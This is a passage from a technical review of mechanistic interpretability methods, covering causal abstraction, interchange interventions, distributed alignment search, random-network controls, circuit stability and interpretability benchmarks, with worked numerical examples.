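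But prediction and control can depend on ruling out other explanations. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability by deleting the circuit behind it needs to know whether another circuit could still produce the ability, even if the first circuit predicts the model's behaviour well. Someone who wants to make the model more polite, and can check the results, may not need to know about other circuits.

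A third approach is to choose between explanations using several criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science for a list of "explanatory virtues", which includes accuracy, simplicity, the ability to explain several observations together, and success in predicting new data. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of this score:

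log(accuracy of the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

Accuracy here means the probability the explanation assigns to the observed data. Suppose an explanation has a log accuracy of −10 and a complexity of 20, so its score is −30. Adding an exception improves the log accuracy to −8 but raises the complexity to 25. The score falls to −33, so the exception is not worth adding.

These criteria can settle some ties, such as that between the counting and gate accounts of network A, since only the counting account predicts the patching result. But they don't guarantee a single best explanation. A score can have many local maxima, so several very different explanations could all be hard to vary, and different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left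 more than one. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

Joshi and colleagues suggest limiting each claim to what the evidence supports. They distinguish associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened on a particular input. If patching a set of components changes the output, this supports a claim about the effect of that intervention on the tested prompts. Calling the components "the mechanism" also implies that they are necessary and that no other mechanism explains the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim and say that showing uniqueness requires ruling out the other mechanisms within a stated class.

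They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This is a pilot study, and many of the cases depend on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. The recommendation is still good, and it fits the GPT-2 results well. Chen and colleagues showed that two circuits with few shared edges can each do the task when everything else is set to zero. That supports the claim that each circuit is sufficient, but their further claim that both are active mechanisms in the normal model needs different evidence.

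Joshi and colleagues may overstate how hard it is to test counterfactual claims. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one component ablated, which is impossible with a person or an economy. But it is still unsettled which value should replace the component's activation and what else should stay fixed.

The pragmatic view has also influenced research priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger safety goal and give quick feedback. It recommends trying simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing before designing more complex ones. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on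 whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They point out that probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents can fail when the data change. This is a practical form of the uniqueness problem. Google DeepMind could answer that researchers can discover such failures by choosing harder proxies, without first settling which explanation is correct. That seems reasonable when researchers can produce the important failures in a test, but it is less reassuring for rare behaviour that no proxy includes.

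The team's stated reasons for changing priorities concern where its work can contribute most to safety and how quickly it can tell whether a method works, so the change is not evidence that unique explanations don't exist. A team could reasonably make the same decision even if every behaviour had exactly one circuit, because finding that circuit might take too long or might not help with the problem at hand. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a broader case for curiosity-driven research, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world.

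## Checking whether a network implements a proposed algorithm

Researchers who have a specific algorithm in mind can test whether a circuit's parts are labeled correctly, which ablation tests do not check. They propose which activations carry each of the algorithm's intermediate values, change those activations, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

### Causal abstraction

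The theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in general. It treats an algorithm as a set of named variables, each computed from earlier ones. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of those variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central requirement as:

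τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Run" gives the values of all variables after the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating must therefore give the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm.

The map can discard detail. In network B, the XOR network with the neurons ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), a variable for "the inputs are equal" is true whenever the two activations are equal, so the map discards how far apart unequal inputs are. Geiger and colleagues use two such pairs of neurons in a hand-built network for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm uses a separate variable to record whether each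 pair matches, then compares the two variables.

### One interchange intervention

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it computes S = x + y and then S + z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but sets S to 9, its value on the source input, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network implements this algorithm, copying the activation that carries S from the source run into the base run should also produce 12.

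Suppose the network has these two hidden neurons, with no nonlinear step:

h1 = 0.6·(x + y) − 0.8·z

h2 = 0.8·(x + y) + 0.6·z

output = −0.2·h1 + 1.4·h2

| Copied from the source run | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
| Neuron 1 | (0.6, 4.2) | 5.76 |
| Neuron 2 | (−0.6, 10.8) | 15.24 |
| Both neurons | (0.6, 10.8) | 15 |
| The component along (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 9) | 12 |

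S is the component of the activation vector along the direction (0.6, 0.8), since 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2 = x + y. Neither neuron represents S by itself. Copying that component raises it from 3 to 9, which adds 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activations.

One successful trial is weak evidence because a different algorithm could produce the same result. For example, it could compute T = y + z and then x + T. Swapping in T = 11 from the same source gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap.

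For example, suppose we keep the base input and use the sources (4, 5, 6), (4, 5, 7), (2, 0, 1) and (7, 1, 0). Copying the component along (0.6, 0.8) from each source makes the network output 12, 12, 5 and 11. The S algorithm predicts all four outputs, so its IIA is 100%. If we assume this direction carries T instead, the rival algorithm predicts 12, 13, 2 and 2. Only the first matches, so its IIA is 25%. On tasks with only two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%.

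### Resampling what should not matter

An interchange intervention tests a prediction about how the output will change, whereas causal scrubbing tests predictions that it will stay the same. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a statement of which activations researchers can resample without affecting the behaviour.

In the adding network, the hypothesis implies that the component along (0.6, 0.8) depends only on x + y. On the input (1, 2, 3), we can therefore replace that component with its value on (0, 3, 8) or (3, 0, 5), and the output should still be 6. If an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, we can replace it with its value on any input. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

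Causal scrubbing can show that a hypothesis leaves out something important, but it is much worse at showing that a hypothesis includes too much. Suppose a network's hidden layer keeps only the sum x + y, but someone claims that it carries x and y separately. Under this claim, the test may replace the layer's activations only with those from inputs that have the same x and y. These replacements leave x + y unchanged, so the claim passes even though it is wrong. A claim that every detail of the input matters permits no replacements, so it passes automatically.

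Interchange interventions can expose this error. If the layer carried x separately, swapping in only x from (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and swapping in only x from (5, 4, 6) should give 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. But the two source inputs produce identical hidden activations, so no swap at that layer can give both answers.

### Learning where a variable is

In a real network, researchers do not know in advance which direction carries a variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for it by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy. DAS then repeats these steps over many pairs of inputs:

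1. Rotate the base and source activation vectors with an adjustable matrix R.
2. Copy the first k coordinates of the rotated source vector into the rotated base vector.
3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust R to make the algorithm's predicted output more likely.

The network's own weights stay fixed. In the adding network, with k = 1, the only unit vectors that work for every pair are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8).

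Distributed alignment search (DAS) found perfect alignments for a network that judges equality and another that judges whether one word entails another. The entailment variable consisted of separate representations of the two words' identities, so a perfect alignment does not mean that the algorithm describes the computation in full detail. Geiger and colleagues report that for hierarchical equality, no alignment with unrotated neurons worked, but rotating the representation was enough.

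*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca and made k adjustable too, so researchers no longer had to search for it by hand. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle, and concluded that it uses base-10 addition.

### A patch that works through an inactive pathway

DAS can select any direction that produces the predicted output, even if the network doesn't normally use it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this can mislead researchers, because a patch can have exactly the expected effect by activating a dormant pathway that normally plays no part in the behaviour.

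A linear network with three neurons shows how this can happen:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

This network transmits x through neuron 3. Neuron 1 also records x but does not affect the output. Neuron 2 would affect the output, but its activation is always zero.

Suppose we patch the component along (0.707, 0.707, 0) from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). The patch adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source output, as it does for every other pair, so the IIA is 100%. But the patch produced this output by using the value of x in neuron 1 to activate neuron 2, and left neuron 3 unchanged.

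The direction for neuron 3 also scores 100%, as do infinitely many others, so DAS cannot identify the right one from IIA alone. Ablation does not expose the illusion either. Setting the component along (0.707, 0.707, 0) to zero gives activations of (x/2, −x/2, x) and an output of zero, so the direction also looks necessary. Patching the neurons separately is more informative, because patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone has no effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that researchers need additional evidence that a patched subspace is faithful, but they do not reject subspace patching.

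In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how the patches were trained and evaluated.

The definition matters in the adding network, whose output does not change when the activations move along (0.99, 0.14). Half of the squared length of the S direction lies along that line, so a rule against directions with a disconnected part would wrongly reject it. Removing the disconnected part makes the result worse, because patching along the remaining direction gives 15 instead of 12.

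The adding network produces its patched activations, (3, 9), on the input (4, 5, 3), but no input to the three-neuron network produces its patched activations, (3, 2, 1). Checking whether patched activations resemble normal ones is therefore useful, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up this problem. The check cannot be too strict, though, because a legitimate interchange intervention may combine values that never occur together in real inputs.

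### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

DAS considers only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to new coordinates can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

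- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption fails for the adding network, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same hidden activations. Under the rival algorithm, setting T to 11 should give 12 for the first input and 13 for the second. Identical activations can't produce both outputs, so no map can align the rival algorithm with that layer. Transformers discard less information, and Sutter and colleagues proved that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations.

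To see how the proof works, imagine a different adding network that keeps all inputs distinct. We give every input its own code number and choose a map that writes this number in both of two coordinates. If (1, 2, 3) has code 17 and (4, 5, 6) has code 42, the map turns their activations into (17, 17) and (42, 42). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can calculate any variable from either one. We declare that the first coordinate carries T.

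Swapping that coordinate from the source into the base gives (42, 17). No input produces this vector, so we can choose which activations it corresponds to. The code 42 means T is 11, and the code 17 means x is 1, so the rival algorithm's answer is 12. We match (42, 17) with an unused activation vector that makes the network output 12, and do the same for every other combination. An unused vector is always available, because there are only countably many combinations but uncountably many vectors that produce each output.

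The map is in effect an enormous lookup table. We carried out the rival algorithm ourselves when we built the map, and the network only produced the answer we had chosen. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect IIA is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex, not that networks run every algorithm.

### Can training find such maps?

The theorem proves only that these maps exist. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find them by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and measuring IIA on held-out examples.

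One experiment used a small MLP that solved the hierarchical equality task almost perfectly. With rotations as the alignment maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was lower in the third layer than in the first two, which seems to show where the network stores the two equality variables. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so this evidence about location disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80% IIA even in networks with random weights.

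In their most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to compute (P and Q) or (Q and R), where P, Q and R each state whether two vectors are equal. The formula Q and (P or R) gives the same answers with different intermediate values. They trained one network to use the first formula and the other to use the second, by rewarding each for responding correctly to interchange interventions. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was almost perfect for the formula each network had learned, but for the other formula it was only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. Nonlinear maps gave almost perfect IIA for both formulas in both networks, so the test could no longer identify which formula a network had learned.

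They also tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving the object is the first or second name mentioned. Nonlinear maps achieved near-perfect IIA in randomly initialised models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although such models cannot do the task. The maps must therefore have supplied much of the ability credited to the models. The IIA of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the largest model's accuracy during training.

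The search failed for one hierarchical equality algorithm, which copies the first object into its internal variable and does the remaining computation later. IIA stayed near 50%, even with nonlinear maps. When Sutter and colleagues reduced the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, IIA on those examples rose above 99%, so the map could memorise a small set but not fit a large one.

### Limiting the map

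Restricting the map to rotations prevents it from acting as a lookup table, because it must apply the same linear operation to every activation vector. This makes a high IIA informative again, as the experiment with the two formulas shows. But the restriction assumes that the network encodes each variable in a linear subspace. If it doesn't, researchers using DAS may reject the algorithm that the network uses.

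Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. Symbols in different positions can then lie on the same line, so no linear subspace separates them. In their 2025 paper, they knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, which gives linear maps some support. Still, a low IIA with a linear map could mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the encoding is nonlinear. Allowing nonlinear maps could instead produce a high IIA for an algorithm the network doesn't implement. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between these risks the non-linear representation dilemma.

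Simple maps do not guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect alignments in tiny XOR networks without elaborate maps, and researchers have proposed rival algorithms for networks trained on modular addition. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even linear maps reached a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can also add some ability the model lacks.

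Researchers have proposed other limits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps of bounded size, which cannot greatly amplify a faint signal. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris suggest allowing only subspaces that fit the rules linguists use to describe language. This would exclude many contrived maps, but it could also exclude a solution linguists had not thought of.

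Requiring linearity may be stricter than necessary. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers representations in which each variable has its own block of coordinates. It proves that any reversible change within a block, linear or not, preserves the alignment if we update the map to match. Reordering the coordinates also preserves it, as long as we keep track of which block each one belongs to. Every other kind of change breaks at least one possible alignment.

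For example, suppose binary coordinates X1 and X2 each carry one variable, and we replace them with Y1 = X1 XOR X2 and Y2 = X2. We now need both new coordinates to recover X1, and to set X1 to 0 we have to copy the current value of Y2 into Y1 instead of setting one coordinate to a fixed value.

The result shows how much freedom is harmless once we have the right blocks, but it does not show how to find them. Requiring separate blocks does not rule out the lookup table, because the table also assigns each variable its own coordinate.

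### Testing the map on new cases

A lookup table should fail on inputs that were not used to build it, so held-out tests are an alternative to restricting the map. These tests depend crucially on how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. In the main indirect-object experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested only with names that did not appear in the training sentences, they could not find a working map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, nonlinear maps still had perfect IIA, and linear maps scored reasonably high.

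This result is encouraging because it distinguishes the trained model from the random one without assuming linear encoding. But it covers only one task and one size of model, and although passing the test shows that a map generalises to new names, another algorithm might also pass.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and use generalisation as the main test of whether an algorithm explains a network's behaviour. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations trivially. They allow that a network can implement an algorithm under even a very complex map, because the map would in principle let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they say that not every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict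 what happens in new situations. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, the child should also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell up from down.

Being able to control a network's output seems too weak a test of whether it implements an algorithm. With the lookup table, we have to work out the algorithm's answer before we can choose the activations that produce it. We could "control" a pocket calculator in the same way, by doing a sum on paper and typing in the result. The requirement to generalise is a much better test, because it requires the network's own processing to compute part of the answer.

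Ordinary held-out data can still be misleading if two properties always occur together. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes image classifiers that made no errors on new images of the kind they had trained on. When the researchers changed one property at a time, the classifiers' outputs differed from the intended shape-based rule half the time, because the classifiers had learned to use colour. A map could have the same flaw, and more test images of the same kind would not reveal it.

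An average IIA can also hide which inputs an algorithm works on. Suppose the algorithm describes a network perfectly on 80% of inputs, and a swap succeeds only when both the base and the source come from that group. With random pairs, the IIA is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A network that loosely follows the algorithm on all inputs could get the same score. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes grouping inputs so that swaps within a group give the results the algorithm predicts, then training a classifier to predict a new input's group. Researchers can then limit their claim to the inputs where the algorithm works, which makes the claim more likely to be true.

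Some recent work makes alignments easier to find but no closer to unique. DAS normally needs a dataset that gives the right answer for every swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) introduces a method that instead lets the researcher specify which answers a variable can produce and which one an intervention should yield. The method performed about as well as supervised alignment on a standard benchmark. A version trained both to find variables and to control them produced the requested answer in 94.8% of held-out cases. However, a patch through a dormant pathway can also control the answer, so showing that the model normally uses the variable would take separate evidence.

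## Controls: random networks and networks with known mechanisms

Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to align an algorithm almost perfectly with random language models that could not do the task, so a high score from such maps is weak evidence about a trained model. Researchers can run the same check on any interpretability method by applying it to networks that have learned nothing and measuring how often it still reports a finding. They can also apply the method to networks whose mechanisms they already know, to measure how often it finds those mechanisms.

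### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random ones. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but in one they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

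A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. A judge model used each description to decide whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The description's score, called AUROC, is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to 0.5. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly.

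The latents differed more than their scores did. One latent in a random model was active on the token "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in "Hans Christian Anderson". A latent in the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in text about economic development. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. Entropy is zero for a latent that responds to one token and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. It rose through the layers of the trained models and tended to be lower in the random ones.

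The descriptions of the random models' latents can be correct, because a random network can preserve structure from its inputs. Suppose each input vector is x = D·z, where the columns of D are fixed directions and most entries of z are zero. A random weight matrix W turns x into (W·D)·z, which has the same sparse z and new directions. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "Christian" in a network that has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs can make their inputs sparser, and leave open which effect explains their results.

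Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average description score is not enough to show that SAE latents reflect learned computation, and their results support this well. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. Other measures, such as entropy and the share of latents that recur across seeds, do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer of these recurring latents in a random GPT-2 than in a trained one.

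### Testing against many random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones, because a single random network does not show how much a score varies by chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond.

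The proposed test runs the same method on the trained network and on B random networks, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Researchers used this control to test probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech and is preserved even by random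 layers.

The choice of what to randomise should depend on the claim being tested. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised all the later layers, the variance explained fell to 38% by the last layer, and probes on the trained layers explained significantly more. If they had randomised the embeddings too, they would have attributed to the later layers geographic information that the embeddings already contained. Other controls include randomising one layer, shuffling the labels, or using an earlier training checkpoint.

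Outperforming a random network is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Passing it shows that training contributed something, but several conflicting explanations could all pass. The paper therefore also asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors.

Whether one explanation is best can depend on which questions we ask about the network. Suppose components A and B both copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone is a sufficient circuit, so preferring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied. We can break the tie by also asking what the network outputs if we set A to 1 when X is 0. It outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it leaves A out, and the same test with B rules out {A}. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly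 in every case. We knew which interventions to try in this example, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding them in a large network as an open problem.

### How much a circuit changes with the prompts

A circuit also depends on which prompts the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG, the circuit search that averages gradients over blended inputs. They made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed (a bootstrap), ran the whole search on each, and computed the edge overlap between pairs of circuits.

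| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Choosing a later year | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The average overlap is 0.56, close to that of two ten-edge circuits that share seven edges (7/13, or 0.54). Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its overlap is above 0.8. The one circuit that passes does little to support the threshold, because it had a single edge, and a search that returns the same edge every time gets a perfect score.

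Many of the unstable circuits also reproduced the model's behavior poorly. On the indirect-object task, the circuits for both Llama models gave a different answer from the full model about two thirds of the time. When the researchers generated new datasets instead of resampling one, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the model on only 15% of prompts, and their overlap was 0.86. Some of the measured instability therefore probably comes from searches that had not found a working circuit.

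Some of the variation comes from the model. Even when the researchers measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The circuits also varied with the search settings. In 330 circuits found with different settings for the year task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, and just seven of those were in more than 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that several circuits are equally good, since more data or better estimates might remove part of the variation.

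### Analysing a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) is the best-known precedent for testing methods on a system that people already understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, while it ran three video games. Because engineers designed the chip, we know that a good explanation of it would describe registers that store numbers, circuits that do arithmetic, and a decoder that interprets instructions.

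In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. For 1,565 of them, this changed nothing, and for another 1,560 it stopped every game. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. Each transistor carries out a tiny general-purpose step that one game happens to need, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would misdescribe its function, even if disabling it stops only Donkey Kong. With the other methods, they also found patterns in the data, but these didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

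These methods could work better on a trained network than on a chip, because its neurons may have recognisable meanings, which transistors lack. They could also work worse, because the network may have backup components that hide the effect of an ablation. Researchers have therefore built neural networks with known mechanisms to test the methods on.

### Planting a mechanism in a transformer

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights. The programs use a small language called RASP, whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. Consider a program that reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

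1. Set is_x to 1 if the token is "x", and to 0 otherwise.
2. Average is_x over the current and all earlier positions.

Tracr can build a transformer that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence "a x b x", the variable is_x, which marks each "x" with a 1, is 0, 1, 0, 1 and the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream. It sets the weights of an MLP layer to read the token and write is_x, and the weights of an attention head in the next layer to attend equally to every position so far and write the average of is_x. We know the role of every part because Tracr sets the weights without training.

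Networks like this are an easy test because each variable has its own coordinates. A method that reads one coordinate at a time would do well on them and could still fail on a trained model.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains ordinary transformers to contain a chosen circuit. The method starts with a program's known circuit and assigns each variable to a component of the transformer. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs and responds correctly to interchange interventions. Components outside the planned circuit can still influence the output, so a strict version of the training also swaps their activations and penalises any change in the output. Only the strict version produced networks that correctly implemented the circuits.

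The resulting collection has 86 networks. On them, ACDC was much better at finding the true circuits than an older method that learns masks, and about as good as EAP-IG. The networks are very small, and each contains one algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. *InterpBench* presents them as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on them will not work on the largest models. That inference is reasonable, though a method could also fail because the planted circuit has an unnatural layout. Success on these networks is much weaker evidence of how a method will perform on large models.

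### Scoring methods on a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on real language models as well as on a planted circuit. It uses four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It fixes the second input for every patching experiment, so that all methods have the same thing to explain, and includes a private test set.

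For circuits, they build a series of circuits of increasing size and compute the faithfulness f of each, where 0 means no better than ablating everything and 1 means the same logit difference as the full model. With k as the share of edges kept, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR rises as circuits favour the right answer more strongly, while CMD rises with any departure from the model's behaviour. If a method's circuits have f = 1 at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. If they have f = 1.5 at every size, CPR improves to 1.5 but CMD worsens to 0.5. A circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does by leaving out parts that work against that answer, such as GPT-2's negative name movers.

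The planted circuit is for the indirect-object task. There, AUROC is the probability that a method scores a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. For a 2025 workshop competition, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported scores for new and existing methods, including these:

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | CPR, GPT-2 small (higher is better) |
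|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | not reported |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| EAP, patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| Average of four methods | not reported | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 |
| Bootstrapped edge selection | not reported | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 |

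The table's CMD and CPR figures are all for the indirect-object task, and its last two rows are competition entries. Bootstrapped edge selection uses the instability that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured to filter edges, discarding those whose estimated effect changes sign when the prompts are resampled. Its CMD is the lowest or joint lowest in both CMD columns, where there was little room for improvement, but its CPR is well below that of the average of four methods. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for EAP with patching.

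CMD is always at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 cannot come from the same circuits. One method's two scores can therefore refer to different selections of edges.

The methods also rank differently on the planted circuit than on the real models. EAP with mean ablation beats EAP-IG with blended inputs on the planted circuit but does far worse on GPT-2 and Qwen. The planted network may be unrepresentative, or the CMD test may be biased towards methods that use patching, because it uses patching itself.

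MIB's other track tests methods for locating a variable in a model's activations. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best and that SAE latents were no better than the raw coordinates of the activation vector. In the competition, Arad and colleagues report large gains from low-dimensional and nonlinear maps. Given Sutter and colleagues' results, the gains from nonlinear maps need a random-network control before anyone credits them to the model.

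### Is the reference circuit the only right answer?

Scoring a method against a reference circuit assumes that other circuits are wrong. If two heads do the same job and the reference lists only one, a method that returns the other gets no credit, even though its circuit works. InterpBench's strict training makes this less likely, because components outside the planted circuit should have no effect. GPT-2 had no such training, so the circuits that researchers found in it by hand lack this safeguard.

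Even a planted circuit can require interpretation. Geng and colleagues found cases where faithfulness ranked a worse circuit above the one planted in InterpBench, but they first had to convert the planted circuits from lists of components into lists of edges. Copying the published edges could omit contributions that the networks rely on, so they kept every outgoing connection of each listed component. A method that returned only the essential connections would then look incomplete when compared with the converted circuit.

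### Auditing one circuit claim

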